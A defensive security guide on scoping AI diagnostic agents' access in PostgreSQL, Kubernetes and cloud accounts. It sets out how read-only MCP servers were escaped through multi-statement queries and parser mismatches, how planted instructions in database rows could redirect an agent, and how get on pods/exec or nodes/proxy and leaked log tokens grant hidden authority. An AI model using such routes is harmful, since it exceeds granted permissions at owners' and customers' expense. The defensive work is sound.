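Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025), by the research group of a company that sells monitoring software, found that the driver accepted several statements in one call. A query could therefore end the read-only transaction and then run statements limited only by the permissions of the server's role. By the time the server tried to roll back, no transaction was open and the changes were permanent.

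An attacker could persuade an agent to send a query that escapes the read-only transaction, but an agent might also send one by accident. SQL scripts often contain their own COMMIT, and a model trained on such scripts could include one in a call. Datadog doesn't report an accidental case.

The flaw was present in the first version, released on 19 November 2024, and a researcher reported it eight days later. Datadog's engineer, who did not know of that report, sent another with a patch on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, which maintains its own copy of the server, fixed that copy on 9 April, the day it received the patch. Anthropic fixed its source code and archived the project on 29 May, but never published the repaired version for download. Datadog's summary gives a later date, 10 July, for the server's deprecation.

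When Datadog published its study on 21 August 2025, the flawed package was still getting about 21,000 downloads a week from npm, a public library of JavaScript software, and about 1,000 a week from Docker Hub. Archiving the project had therefore not stopped the flawed version from spreading. Automated systems make many such downloads, so these figures do not measure how many live databases use the package.

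Datadog's fix sends the query as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL allows to contain only one statement. It also closes the connection after each call, so that changes a query makes to the session don't carry over to the next caller.

### How one repair failed in pgAdmin

The same flaw turned up ten months later in pgAdmin 4, a widely used program for managing PostgreSQL databases. Its AI assistant ran the model's queries in a read-only transaction, but a query could end that transaction. CVE Program's *pgAdmin 4* (2026), published on 18 June 2026, describes how an attacker could exploit this without using the assistant, by planting an instruction in a row, column or comment that the assistant might read. The resulting query would run with the permissions of the person using pgAdmin, who is often an administrator.

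The record rates this flaw's severity at 9.0 but describes 8.0 as also defensible, because a model does not always follow a planted instruction. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added a note on 22 June that lists no known exploitation.

In version 9.16 of pgAdmin 4, the developers added a parser that required each query to contain exactly one statement, beginning with one of six permitted words. A second flaw became known six weeks later. The parser and PostgreSQL handled a backslash before a quotation mark differently, so they could end the quoted text in different places and find different numbers of statements in the same query. According to OSV's *pgAdmin 4* (2026), the parser could treat text as a single SELECT when PostgreSQL ran it as four statements.

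A first attempt to repair this also failed because it requested prepared statements in a way that the driver ignores under pgAdmin's default settings. The final repair, in version 9.17, changes the setting on the assistant's own connection so that the driver has to use them. In tests, PostgreSQL 18 then rejected the query. This repair is sounder than the parser because PostgreSQL itself now checks whether the text contains more than one statement.

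### How common these flaws are

Datadog's study and the pgAdmin records each describe a single product. In July 2026, Maximilian Hildebrand, an independent security tester, reportedly published a broader survey of ways around the read-only mode of 14 MCP servers for SQL databases. The count comes from Vivek's (2026) summary in *MCP Servers for SQL*, not from Hildebrand's own posts. Vivek sorts the failures into incomplete blocklists, poor checks on what a query contains, and tools that paste a caller's input directly into SQL. One blocklist missed a SET command that can change a database user's password. The affected servers include MariaDB's official one. In at least one case on PostgreSQL, Hildebrand reportedly ran code on the database's machine.

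Vivek founded Draxlr, which sells protected access to databases, and misdates Datadog's August 2025 study to April 2026. The summary also omits the number of servers Hildebrand tested, so readers can't tell from it what share had flaws. But the kinds of failure it describes match those in the documented cases.

Teams that already use one of the affected tools can compare their version with this list.

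| Tool | Disclosed | Affected versions | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reference PostgreSQL server | 21 August 2025 | 0.1.0 to 0.6.2 | None published by Anthropic; Zed's copy has it from 0.1.4 | Datadog Security Labs |
| ExecuteAutomation database server | 16 September 2025 | Up to 1.1.0 | None listed | OSV |
| pgAdmin 4 AI assistant, first flaw | 18 June 2026 | 9.13 to 9.15 | 9.16, incomplete | CVE Program |
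| pgAdmin 4 AI assistant, second flaw | 31 July 2026 | 9.13 to 9.16 | 9.17 | OSV |
| Postgres MCP Pro | 4 September 2026 | Up to 0.3.0 | None by early September 2026 | Callahan |
| AWS PostgreSQL server, both flaws | 4 and 9 September 2026 | Before 1.1.7 | 1.1.7 | AWS |
| AWS MySQL server | 9 September 2026 | Up to 1.0.21 | 1.0.23 | AWS |

### Why a SELECT can have effects

Even a tool that allows only a single SELECT statement can cause changes, because queries can call functions. The tool can't ban all functions, because agents need them to count errors or find which session is blocking another. Most functions only calculate or look something up, but three kinds matter for a read-only agent.

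Some functions read files on the database's machine. PostgreSQL reserves broad file access for superusers and members of a built-in role, `pg_read_server_files`. PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* warns that this role and the related roles for writing files and running programs bypass the database's permission checks on files, and that someone could use them to gain superuser powers. An administrator who grants the file-reading role because its name sounds read-only may therefore be granting much more than read access.

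Other functions cancel a query or end a session. An ordinary role can use them on its own sessions, and membership of `pg_signal_backend` extends this to any session except a superuser's. Suppose the shop had given `run_query` the same login as the stock import. At 2 a.m., the agent could have ended the import's session with a SELECT. That would have released the lock, but the shop wanted to leave that kind of change to the engineer. If checkout used the same login too, a mistaken agent could have cut off customers while they were paying.

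The third kind is functions that run with their owner's rights. PostgreSQL normally runs a function with the caller's permissions, but a developer can mark it SECURITY DEFINER to use the owner's instead. CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL services company, calls such functions powerful but dangerous in *Abusing SECURITY DEFINER functions in PostgreSQL* (2019). The shop might have one called `cancel_order` that lets support staff cancel orders without being able to edit the orders table. PostgreSQL lets every role call a new function unless someone withdraws that permission. An agent that can reach `cancel_order` could therefore cancel an order with a SELECT, although its own role can't update anything.

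A read-only transaction would stop `cancel_order`, because PostgreSQL applies the restriction to everything that happens inside the transaction. It would not stop a function that reads a file or ends a session. Neither action is among the commands that PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* lists as blocked in a read-only transaction. The manual describes the mode as a "high-level notion of read-only that does not prevent all writes to disk".

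### A role for the shop's agent

AWS gives the same advice in both of its PostgreSQL bulletins. The server should log in with a role of its own that can connect, use the schemas it needs and read the tables in them, and whose transactions are read-only by default. A schema is a named group of tables within a database. Suppose the shop keeps its stock table in a schema called `inventory` and its customers and orders in one called `sales`. An administrator could set up the agent's role like this:

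```sql
CREATE ROLE triage_agent LOGIN NOSUPERUSER;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO triage_agent;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA inventory TO triage_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA inventory TO triage_agent;
GRANT pg_read_all_stats TO triage_agent;
ALTER ROLE triage_agent SET default_transaction_read_only = on;
```

The first line creates a role that can log in but is not a superuser. The administrator sets its password separately. The next two lines let the role connect to the database and look up objects in `inventory`. The fourth lets it read the tables that exist in that schema when the administrator runs the command. The role cannot read tables added later until someone grants it access. It has no access to `sales`. If diagnosing a later fault requires some of that data, the administrator can grant access to a few columns or a restricted view instead of the whole schema.

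The fifth line lets the agent see the text of other roles' statements in the list of sessions. The shop could use the wider `pg_monitor` role instead, but that role also reveals settings that PostgreSQL normally shows only to superusers, and lets the agent run monitoring functions that may hold locks on tables for a long time. The agent doesn't need either of these abilities to see that the import is blocking forty checkouts.

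The administrator should also not grant the agent the `pg_read_all_data` role. An agent with this role can read every table in every schema, including all the customers' records, even though the role doesn't allow writes and its name sounds suitable for a read-only account.

The last line makes the role's transactions read-only unless the session overrides this setting, which is the main way it differs from the other lines. PostgreSQL lets any session switch its own transactions back to read-write without special permission, so an agent, or an attacker controlling the agent, could do so. Outside a read-only transaction, the role can also change the stored default for its future sessions. Only a read replica prevents every session from switching the restriction off.

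If the agent turns off the read-only default and tries to update the stock table, PostgreSQL still refuses the update because `triage_agent` has no UPDATE permission. The agent can't grant itself that permission. Only the table's owner, a superuser, or someone they have given the right to grant it can do so. The default is still worth having because it stops a function like `cancel_order` from writing unless the session turns the default off, and it can catch an accidental write if an administrator has granted too much.

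To check the grants, a tester should log in directly as `triage_agent`, switch the session from its read-only default to read-write, and try an UPDATE whose condition matches no rows. If the session is still read-only, PostgreSQL may report only that it cannot run an UPDATE in a read-only transaction, which doesn't show whether the role has permission to write. PostgreSQL checks permissions before it looks for rows, so the test works without changing any rows, even if the role can write. If the grants are correct, PostgreSQL returns a permission-denied error for the table.

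This role would have limited the damage in nearly all the PostgreSQL cases above. With the reference server and pgAdmin, a query could still have escaped its read-only transaction, but PostgreSQL would then have blocked changes to the shop's tables. An attack using AWS's more serious flaw would have failed, because `triage_agent` can't run programs on the database's machine. The function that Postgres MCP Pro let through could not have read the machine's passwords and keys. In ExecuteAutomation's case, the agent could have ended only sessions that used its own login.

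The tool's flag is still useful alongside the role. AWS recommends keeping both, since a filter can reject a query before it reaches the database and may block a function that the role is allowed to call. The flag is also easy to turn on. The shop should not give the server a role with more permissions because the flag is there. Teams do this when they reuse an administrator's login and rely on the read-only setting to make it safe.

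### What the role does not stop

A role without write permission can still change its own session's settings, which causes trouble when several callers share a connection. Datadog demonstrated this on the reference server with a query that escaped its read-only transaction and set the statement time limit to one millisecond. The server then returned the connection to the pool without resetting the limit. Any later query on that connection failed if it took longer than a millisecond, even if it came from another user. The problem lasted until the pool discarded the connection, which by default happened only after ten seconds without use.

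In the shop, this could leave the agent unable to read the list of sessions during the incident. A query could also raise or remove the time limit that the team had set to protect the database from load, since that limit is also a session setting. Narrower grants would not help, because changing these settings in PostgreSQL requires no table grants. Closing the connection after each call, as Datadog's patch does, stops a changed setting from affecting anyone else.

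The role also has permissions that PostgreSQL grants by default to PUBLIC, a group that includes every role. These let any role connect to a new database, create temporary tables there and call new functions. Revoking one of them from `triage_agent` alone has no effect, because the role still holds it through PUBLIC. The administrator has to revoke it from PUBLIC and then grant it only to the roles that need it, which for `cancel_order` is the support staff's role. Keeping the function in a schema that the agent cannot use gives further protection.

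Databases created before PostgreSQL 15 need another check because they may still let every role create tables in the default schema, `public`, even after an upgrade. An agent with the role above could then switch off the read-only default and create and fill its own tables there. It could not alter the shop's existing tables, but it could use up disk space that they need.

An ordinary role can also change its own password. If an agent did this, whether by mistake or because of a planted instruction, the MCP server could not log in the next time it needed a new connection. The shop would lose its diagnostic agent until an administrator reset the password, though its customers' data would not change.

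PostgreSQL has built-in functions that let any role take advisory locks, which programs use to coordinate with each other, even in a read-only transaction. If the shop's import used one to prevent two copies from running at once, the agent could take the same lock and keep the import waiting, even without access to the stock table.

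## Whether get, list and watch permissions are harmless in a Kubernetes cluster

A Kubernetes role can block an agent's writes as firmly as a PostgreSQL role can, but it's easier to misjudge what the Kubernetes role permits. The usual diagnostic role grants only the verbs `get`, `list` and `watch`, whose effects depend on the resource. For pods, the small groups of containers in which Kubernetes runs programs, they return a description of what is running. If the role also covers Secret objects, they return the passwords and keys stored there. On two other resources, `get` alone has let callers run commands inside containers. Kubernetes closed one of these gaps by default in December 2025 but has left the other open.

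### How Kubernetes decides whether to allow a request

For each request, the API server identifies the verb, the resource and, for most resources, the namespace. A resource is a type of object, such as pods or deployments. (A deployment records which version of a program should run, and how many copies.) Some resources have subresources, which are parts of an object or operations on it that need their own permission.

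Suppose the shop's programs run in a namespace called `shop`, and the agent requests the log of a checkout pod. The API server checks whether the agent may `get` the subresource `pods/log` in `shop`. Permission to read `pods` doesn't include the logs or `pods/exec`, which is another subresource.

An administrator writes permissions as rules. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC*, a guide to Google's managed version of Kubernetes, explains that each rule combines verbs, resources and the API groups those resources belong to. Pods belong to the core group, written as an empty string, and deployments belong to the `apps` group. A Role holds rules for one namespace, while a ClusterRole holds rules that can apply to one namespace or the whole cluster. The administrator uses a binding to give the role to a user, a group or a service account, which is an identity for a program.

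Rules can only grant permissions, so an administrator can't write a role for "everything except Secrets" and has to list what the agent may read. The API server allows a request if any rule in any of the caller's roles matches it, so giving a narrow role to an account that already has a broad one doesn't reduce its access.

The API server chooses the verb from the HTTP method. A GET request for one object counts as `get`. A GET request for a whole collection counts as `list`, or as `watch` if the caller asks for later changes too. A POST request counts as `create`. This usually separates reading from changing, but it fails to do so when a connection opens with a GET request and then carries commands.

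### Reading everything compared with the built-in view role

The quickest way to write a read-only role is to grant `get`, `list` and `watch` on `*`, the wildcard for all resources. This role covers Secrets. The wildcard also matches subresources, so the role covers `pods/exec` and every other subresource that has a `get` permission, even though none of its verbs sounds like a write.

Kubernetes also has a much narrower built-in ClusterRole, `view`. It gives read access to most objects in a namespace, including pods, events, deployments and pod logs, but not to `pods/exec`, roles or bindings. It also excludes Secrets, because they can contain service account tokens that would let anyone who read them act as those accounts.

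In the shop, an agent with the `view` role could see that checkout takes its database password from a Secret called `checkout-db`, but not the password itself. An agent with the wildcard role could read the password and log in to PostgreSQL as checkout, which is allowed to change orders and stock. It would then bypass the careful grants made to `triage_agent`.

The `view` role is a reasonable starting point, but the permissions it grants can change. Software that adds new object types to a cluster can also add permission to read them to `view`. Google Cloud advises administrators to check what a default role grants before binding anyone to it. The role also allows reading ConfigMaps, which hold ordinary settings and sometimes passwords stored there by mistake.

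### Why list and watch reveal a Secret's contents

An administrator might allow `list` on Secrets but not `get`, mistakenly expecting the agent to see only their names. This mistake is easy to make because the standard command-line tool, `kubectl`, by default shows each Secret's name, type, age and number of entries, but not its values.

The API server can return every object in full in response to a `list` request, and the caller only has to choose a more detailed output format to see them. Kubernetes warns in its good-practice guide that `list` and `watch` reveal the contents of Secrets just as `get` does. The values arrive in base64, which anyone can decode without a key. Encrypting the cluster's stored data doesn't help either, because the API server decrypts a Secret before sending it to a caller with permission to read it.

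`list` can expose more than `get`. An access rule can restrict `get` to a few named objects, but an ordinary `list` request covers every object of its type, so Google Cloud's examples put `list` in a separate rule that names no objects. A caller with only `get` must know a Secret's name to read it, but pod definitions often contain that name. `watch` can return the existing Secrets and then each new version, so a caller who keeps the connection open also receives the new password when a leaked one is replaced.

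A diagnostic agent rarely needs the values stored in Secrets. If a pod can't start because a Secret is missing, Kubernetes records an event that names the Secret. If a service has the wrong database password, its log will normally show failed logins. The agent can report either problem without reading any Secret values.

### How get on pods/exec came to allow commands

Running a command in a container requires a connection that stays open to carry input and output. The client starts with an ordinary HTTP request to convert the connection into a stream. For years, `kubectl` used the SPDY protocol and opened with a POST, which the API server treated as `create`. The newer WebSocket protocol requires the opening request to be a GET, so the API server checked only for `get` permission before passing commands through the connection.

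Red Hat's customers found that a role with `get`, `list` and `watch` on everything let users run commands in pods from a web terminal in OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes. Red Hat's *RBAC rule "get \*" or "get pods/exec" allows exec into Pods* confirms this for OpenShift 4.11. Red Hat's *Add additional authorization to WebSocket stream*, a request to change Kubernetes, says this is the expected behaviour, but that customers would expect running commands to require `create`. It warns that teams could accidentally grant command access through a wildcard, and proposes a second authorization check.

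The problem became more serious when `kubectl` switched to WebSockets by default, for running commands in version 1.30 and for port forwarding in version 1.31. *KEP-4006*, the Kubernetes design document for the change, acknowledges that roles with only `get`, such as a typical viewer role, then unexpectedly allowed users to run commands, attach to the input and output of a running program, and open a network connection to a port inside a pod. This affected viewer roles that teams had written themselves with `get` on the subresources for these operations, but not the built-in `view` role, which doesn't include those subresources.

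Kubernetes added the missing check in version 1.35, announced on 17 December 2025 (Kubernetes, 2025). When a caller opens a WebSocket for any of the three operations, the API server now also requires `create` on the same subresource. According to *feature gates*, Kubernetes' list of switches for cluster features, the check is on by default, but an operator can turn it off if older tools depend on the previous behaviour. Kubernetes plans to remove that option in version 1.38.

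A team that has granted `get` on `pods/exec` therefore needs to know both the cluster's version and this setting to tell whether the grant lets its holder run commands. Leaving `pods/exec` out of the role is simpler, because the API server then refuses exec requests on any version.

### Why get on nodes/proxy still allows commands

Each machine in a cluster, called a node, runs the kubelet, a program that starts and stops the node's containers. The kubelet has an API separate from the API server's. Monitoring tools use it to read metrics, logs and the list of pods on the machine. The same API can run commands in any container on that machine, and Kubernetes put nearly all of the kubelet API behind one permission, `nodes/proxy`.

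Security engineers already regarded `create` on `nodes/proxy` as dangerous, but vendors of monitoring tools routinely asked for `get`. On 26 January 2026, the security researcher Graham Helton published a demonstration that `get` is enough to run commands. When a caller opens a WebSocket directly to the kubelet, the connection starts with a GET request, so the kubelet checks only for `get` permission and never for `create`. When Helton sent a command to the same address by POST, the kubelet rejected it.

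Helton tested versions 1.34 and 1.35. The new check for `pods/exec` in version 1.35 didn't prevent the attack, because that check is in the API server and a direct connection to the kubelet bypasses it.

An attacker with network access to the kubelet's port and a credential that grants `get` on `nodes/proxy` can run commands in every pod on the machines they can reach, including privileged system pods, and steal other service accounts' tokens. Helton describes how this could lead to control of the whole cluster. The cluster's audit log would record the kubelet's permission check but not the command.

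A diagnostic agent is unlikely to do this by mistake, because it requires building a particular kind of connection. The danger is an agent that follows a planted instruction and has a shell or another tool that can open network connections. Narrow tools that each make one fixed request would stop an attacker from building the connection through the agent, but anyone who copied the agent's token could still build it.

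### The 69 Helm charts

Teams often install monitoring software from a Helm chart, a package that contains the software's Kubernetes objects and the roles it needs. Helton's search found 69 charts that mention `get` on `nodes/proxy`, including charts from Datadog, Elastic, Grafana and New Relic. Two of the 69 come from Komodor, which sells software for troubleshooting Kubernetes, so a team could grant this permission by installing a diagnostic product.

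The count shows that many vendors treated the permission as an ordinary read, but fewer than 69 products are vulnerable by default. Some charts include the permission only if the customer turns on an option. Cilium, a networking product, needs it only with an identity system called Spire. At least eight of the charts are variants of one product, vcluster, and some charts are pre-release versions. Helton doesn't estimate how many clusters use the charts.

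Some later accounts drop these qualifications. Limanowski and Brown (2026), in *When “Read-Only” Isn’t*, describe all 69 as widely used charts that grant `nodes/proxy` permissions. Both work for Horizon3.ai, which sells automated security tests, including one for this flaw.

### The maintainers' reply

Helton reported the problem on 1 November 2025. The Kubernetes security team replied on 23 January 2026 that the behaviour was working as intended and would not receive a CVE number. The team agreed that `nodes/proxy` is a risk but argued that a fix would require a second permission check in both the kubelet and the API server, which it called "brittle, architecturally incorrect, and potentially incomplete". It preferred to give monitoring tools narrower permissions so that they would no longer need `nodes/proxy`.

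Helton objected that Kubernetes had just added a second check of this kind for `pods/exec`, and that the kubelet already requires separate permissions for some of its addresses. Narrower permissions for monitoring also leave the faulty check in place for anyone who still has `nodes/proxy`. Tools that legitimately need to run commands through the kubelet have no narrower permission to use.

Helton's best argument is the comparison with `pods/exec`, because it shows that the maintainers consider the same mismatch worth fixing there. Their answer is adequate for a new diagnostic role, since an agent can get pod logs through the API server and doesn't need to run commands. But that answer is of little help to a team that granted `nodes/proxy` years ago and may not know which tools still have it.

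Two days after Helton's disclosure, the Kubernetes maintainers strengthened the warning in their good-practice guide. The guide now states that `get` on `nodes/proxy` "is not a read-only permission" and that this access bypasses audit logging and admission control, which checks changes before Kubernetes accepts them.

### What version 1.36 changed

Kubernetes 1.36, announced on 22 April 2026, includes fine-grained kubelet authorization as a stable feature (Kubernetes, 2026). It adds separate permissions for reading a machine's list of pods, the kubelet's health and the kubelet's configuration. Metrics, statistics and the machine's own logs already had separate permissions. The feature first appeared in version 1.32, has been on by default since 1.33, and can't be turned off in 1.36.

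When a caller requests the list of pods, for example, the kubelet first checks whether the caller has `get` on `nodes/pods`. If not, it checks for `nodes/proxy` and allows the request if the caller has that permission. Kubernetes kept this second check so that existing monitoring tools would still work after an upgrade.

Old `nodes/proxy` grants therefore still work in version 1.36 and still allow commands. If the shop installed a monitoring tool two years ago with `get` on `nodes/proxy`, upgrading the cluster doesn't make that tool's token safer. Adding the narrower permissions to its role doesn't help either, because rules can only add permissions. The administrator has to find out what the tool reads, grant the narrower permissions it needs, and then remove `nodes/proxy` from every role the tool has.

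The Kubernetes project expects policy software to start flagging or rejecting new `nodes/proxy` grants and says it may eventually deprecate using the permission for monitoring. Limanowski and Brown recommend such a policy now, along with a firewall that lets only the API server and approved monitoring tools reach the kubelet. Helton agrees that blocking the kubelet's port would stop the attack, but hasn't tested what else it might break.

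### A cluster role for the shop's agent

The shop's agent needs to see pods, events, deployments, logs and the load on each machine. Because the stock import is a nightly job, it also needs to read the objects that schedule and run such jobs. An administrator could create these two roles:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: triage-agent
  namespace: shop
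rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "events"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments", "replicasets"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
- apiGroups: ["batch"]
  resources: ["cronjobs", "jobs"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: ClusterRole
metadata:
  name: triage-agent-nodes
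rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["nodes/metrics"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

The first role applies only in the `shop` namespace. It includes replica sets because Kubernetes uses them to keep a deployment's earlier versions, so the agent can compare the current version with the previous one. It omits `watch` because the agent needs the cluster's state only at a given moment and not a continuous stream. No rule covers Secrets, `pods/exec` or `nodes/proxy`, so the API server refuses requests for them.

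The second role has to be a ClusterRole because nodes don't belong to a namespace. Its one permission works only for requests sent directly to the kubelet. The agent would need `nodes/proxy` to read the same metrics through the API server's proxy. If the shop's monitoring system already collects these metrics, the agent should read them there. The administrator can then leave out the second role and block the agent's access to the kubelet's port.

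The administrator also creates a service account called `triage-agent` in `shop` and binds the first role to it with a RoleBinding and the second with a ClusterRoleBinding. The agent shouldn't share the namespace's `default` account, because Kubernetes assigns that account to any pod that doesn't specify another. Google Cloud recommends short-lived tokens, because the older ones stored in Secret objects never expire.

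Get, list and watch permissions cover everything the agent looked up in the cluster at 2 a.m. The agent couldn't restart anything or read checkout's database password from the Secret, but it could still come across a password that someone had written directly into a pod's definition or a log line.

### How to check what the role allows

Reading the role's definition isn't enough, because the account may have other roles as well. An administrator can ask the API server what the account may do:

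```bash
AGENT=system:serviceaccount:shop:triage-agent
kubectl auth can-i --list -n shop --as=$AGENT
kubectl auth can-i list secrets -n shop --as=$AGENT
kubectl auth can-i get pods --subresource=exec -n shop --as=$AGENT
kubectl auth can-i create pods --subresource=exec -n shop --as=$AGENT
kubectl auth can-i get nodes --subresource=proxy --as=$AGENT
```

The `--list` command prints the account's permissions in `shop`, including those it has across the whole cluster. The output will contain a few `create` entries for resources with "review" in their names. These let the account check its own identity and permissions and change nothing in the shop. The other four commands should print "no".

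The administrator needs the `--subresource` option to check whether the agent can run commands in pods. If the administrator types `get pods/exec` instead, `kubectl auth can-i` treats "exec" as the name of a pod. It then prints "yes" because the agent may read pods, whether or not the agent can run commands in them.

The list can also be incomplete if a cloud provider's identity service grants access to the cluster alongside the Kubernetes roles, so it's safer to test the dangerous permissions one by one. The administrator should repeat the checks in other namespaces, and again after installing software that changes roles.

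### A read-only flag with an administrator's credentials

A Kubernetes MCP server can also have a read-only flag. If the server uses an engineer's existing `kubectl` configuration file, it may connect to the cluster as an administrator, and then only the flag blocks changes. The table compares this setup with a server that uses `triage-agent`'s token.

| What the agent tries to do | MCP server uses `triage-agent`'s token | MCP server uses an administrator's credentials with a read-only flag |
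|---|---|---|
| Read checkout's log | The API server allows it | The API server allows it |
| Delete a checkout pod | The API server refuses | The MCP server refuses, if the flag works |
| List the Secrets in `shop` | The API server refuses | The API server returns their contents, unless the MCP server blocks Secrets separately |
| Run a command in a container | The API server refuses | The API server allows it if any tool lets the request through |

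Even if the read-only flag works perfectly, the agent can still read every password stored in the cluster's Secret objects, because listing Secrets is a read. This is the most important difference from a database tool, where the main worry is that a query will get past the flag. A flag that allows every HTTP GET would also repeat the mistake that let commands through WebSockets.

The flag gives no protection if a coding agent with a shell can run `kubectl` itself with the administrator's configuration file. As with AWS profiles, the shop should give the agent a separate file that contains only `triage-agent`'s token, and keep the administrator's file where the agent can't read it.

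## Secrets in readable places and the authority they confer

The shop's agent now has roles that block writes in both PostgreSQL and Kubernetes. Suppose that checkout also calls an outside payment service, and that its error handler logs the whole request whenever such a call fails. At 1:53 a.m., a minute into the fault, a call times out. The handler writes a log line containing the order number, the error and the token that identifies checkout to the payment service. The token can be used to take payments and issue refunds. When the agent searches the logs for timeouts, the results include this line.

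### How reading a secret adds to a role

A secret is any stored value that grants access, such as a password, API key or signing key. The argument that secrets undermine read-only access has four steps:

1. A secret is text, so a tool that returns text can return a secret.
2. Many services check only the value a caller presents. The payment service would accept the token from checkout, the agent or a stranger, because it can't tell them apart.
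3. Whoever reads a secret can therefore do what it permits, as long as it is still valid and they can reach the service that accepts it.
4. The agent's real authority is its own role plus the authority of every secret within its reach.

This total can grow, because one secret may give access to a place that contains others. If the logs also held a key to the shop's cloud storage, the agent might find a database password in a backup there. An administrator who wants to know the agent's full authority has to check what each secret gives access to, including any secrets found along the way, until there is nothing new to check.

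In the shop, both roles would work as intended, so PostgreSQL would reject an UPDATE and the API server would reject a request to delete a pod. But the agent could still pay out the shop's money through a service nobody had given it a role for.

The argument gives an upper limit on what the agent could do but doesn't predict what it will do. To issue a refund, the agent needs a tool that can send the token to the payment service, such as a shell. A narrow tool such as `show_blocking_sessions` can't do that. But even an agent with only narrow tools can spread the token by quoting the log line as evidence in its report, since everyone who can read the incident ticket can then use the token too.

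### Where secrets turn up

Kubernetes Secret objects are the obvious place, and the shop's agent can't read them. The table lists less obvious ones.

| Place | How a secret gets there | What the shop's agent can read |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and stack traces | A program prints a request or a setting when it fails | Everything in the logs it can search |
| Environment values in pod definitions | Someone types in the value instead of referring to a Secret object | All pod definitions in `shop` |
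| ConfigMaps | Someone saves a password among ordinary settings | None, though the built-in `view` role would include them |
| Database tables | An application stores keys for other companies' systems | Tables in `inventory` |
| Deployment history | Kubernetes keeps the pod definitions of earlier versions | Old versions of checkout and other programs in `shop` |

An environment value is a setting that a program receives when it starts. *Read-only agents are still a data leak*, by Tyk, which sells API management software, points out that anyone who can read a pod definition can see the environment values typed into it. Tyk examined a CNCF walkthrough for building an agent that answers questions about a cluster. The agent's role could read pods, pod logs, ConfigMaps and replica sets (which hold the deployment history), so it covered four of the five places in the table. Tyk cautions that read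 access doesn't automatically leak secrets, because much depends on how tidily a team keeps its cluster.

Deployment history can expose a password that a team has removed from the current configuration. Suppose the shop once had a password typed into checkout's definition and later moved it to a Secret object. By default, Kubernetes keeps ten old replica sets for each deployment, and each one contains the pod definition for its version. The agent's role lets it read replica sets to compare versions, so it can also read the old password. The shop had to change the password as well as move it.

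Cloud services keep similar copies of secrets. AWS Lambda, which runs small programs on demand, also gives those programs environment values. *Lambda env var secrets*, from the documentation for the free security scanner cloud-audit, warns that the values also appear in the state files of Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud resources from written definitions. If a team keeps its state file in S3 storage, anyone who can read the file there can read the secrets as plain text.

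The stock import may need a login for each supplier's system. If the shop keeps those logins in a `suppliers` table in the `inventory` schema, the grant on all tables in that schema lets the agent read them, so the administrator should grant access only to named tables instead. The agent can also see a password in the list of sessions if an administrator changes a role's password by typing the new one into an SQL statement. The password is visible for as long as PostgreSQL displays that statement.

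### Service account tokens in a secrets tool's logs

The Secrets Store CSI Driver is a Kubernetes component that fetches secrets from an outside vault, so teams don't have to keep them in the cluster. To identify a program to the vault, the driver can pass on a token for that program's service account. In *[Security Advisory] CVE-2023-2878*, Khan (2023) announced on behalf of the Kubernetes security committee that the driver had been writing these tokens to its log. Anyone who could read the log might have been able to exchange a token with the cloud provider for secrets in the vault.

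The flaw affected only clusters that ran a driver version before 1.3.3 at log level 2 or higher and had configured these token requests. Khan rated the severity at 6.5 out of 10 and told teams that couldn't upgrade immediately to lower the log level. Engineers often raise it during an incident because higher levels record more detail, so in an affected cluster the leak could have started just as an agent began reading the logs.

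A related component that copies vault secrets into the cluster had the same kind of flaw two years later. According to Kubernetes' *[Security Advisory] CVE-2025-7445*, it logged tokens only when a specific error occurred while it prepared data for the vault provider. Version 0.0.2 fixes this.

Both components exist to protect secrets, so programmers who ignore security can't be the whole explanation. Like the shop's error handler, the second flaw writes a secret to the log when something fails. A diagnostic agent searches for failures, so it is more likely to find such a line than someone reading logs at random. The two cases show that well-reviewed software can log secrets, but not how often, since neither advisory estimates how many clusters logged tokens.

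### Why log-only access is not always the mildest grant

Log-only access can be riskier than it looks, even though it opens fewer systems than the other common grants. An administrator can check a table's columns before granting access to it, but a log can contain anything a programmer chose to print. In the shop, the agent can use a secret in the logs to issue refunds, while its database role lets it read stock figures and the text of running statements.

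The central log store also covers more than the cluster role does. Through `pods/log`, the agent can read only the logs of pods that still exist in the `shop` namespace. The log store collects logs from every program and may keep them for months, so a credential for the whole store could let the agent read the payroll system's logs and tokens exposed by faults that the team fixed long ago.

AWS offers a ready-made policy for this grant, *CloudWatchLogsReadOnlyAccess*, which lets its holder list logs, fetch their contents and start searches. AWS wrote the policy for all its customers, so it can't exclude the logs that a particular shop considers sensitive. The shop could write its own policy that covers only the checkout, stock import and database logs. This would keep the agent out of the payroll logs, but it could still read the refund token, which is in the checkout log that the agent needs.

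Hiding a secret elsewhere doesn't keep it out of the logs. AWS's *How do I hide my Lambda function's environment variables and unencrypted text* (2021) describes how to hide a function's environment values in the console and through the API, but notes that the function's own code can still print them to its log.

### What broad cloud reader roles return

A team that investigates faults across a whole cloud account may give its agent one of the provider's general reader roles. AWS has two with similar names. ReadOnlyAccess covers every resource in the account, and AWS warns that its holder can also read the data in S3 storage and DynamoDB tables. ViewOnlyAccess lets its holder list resources and see basic facts about them, but not their contents. On its user forum, CloudQuery, which makes cloud inventory software, counted 273 services in the first policy and 93 in the second, probably in early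 2024.

AWS's broader policy, *ReadOnlyAccess*, lets an agent read most of the places where people leave secrets by mistake. The version of 18 May 2026 permits reading log events, S3 files, DynamoDB rows, application settings in Systems Manager and the configuration of Lambda functions. It also permits receiving messages from queues, which temporarily hides those messages from other programs. In Secrets Manager, AWS's vault, the agent can read the names and descriptions of secrets but not the secrets themselves.

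*Unwanted Permissions that may impact security when using the ReadOnlyAccess policy* (Montoro, 2022) identified at least 41 permissions in the AWS policy that can lead to improper access to data. That count is out of date because AWS revises the policy often. The policy was at version 185 in May 2026 and had reached version 188 by 21 July.

ViewOnlyAccess is the better starting point for an agent, but it can still expose secrets. Datadog's *Secrets exposed in Lambda function environment variables* points out that permission to list Lambda functions also reveals the values of their environment variables, and that both ViewOnlyAccess and SecurityAudit, a policy for compliance checks, include this permission. A team should move any passwords from those variables into a vault before giving an agent either policy.

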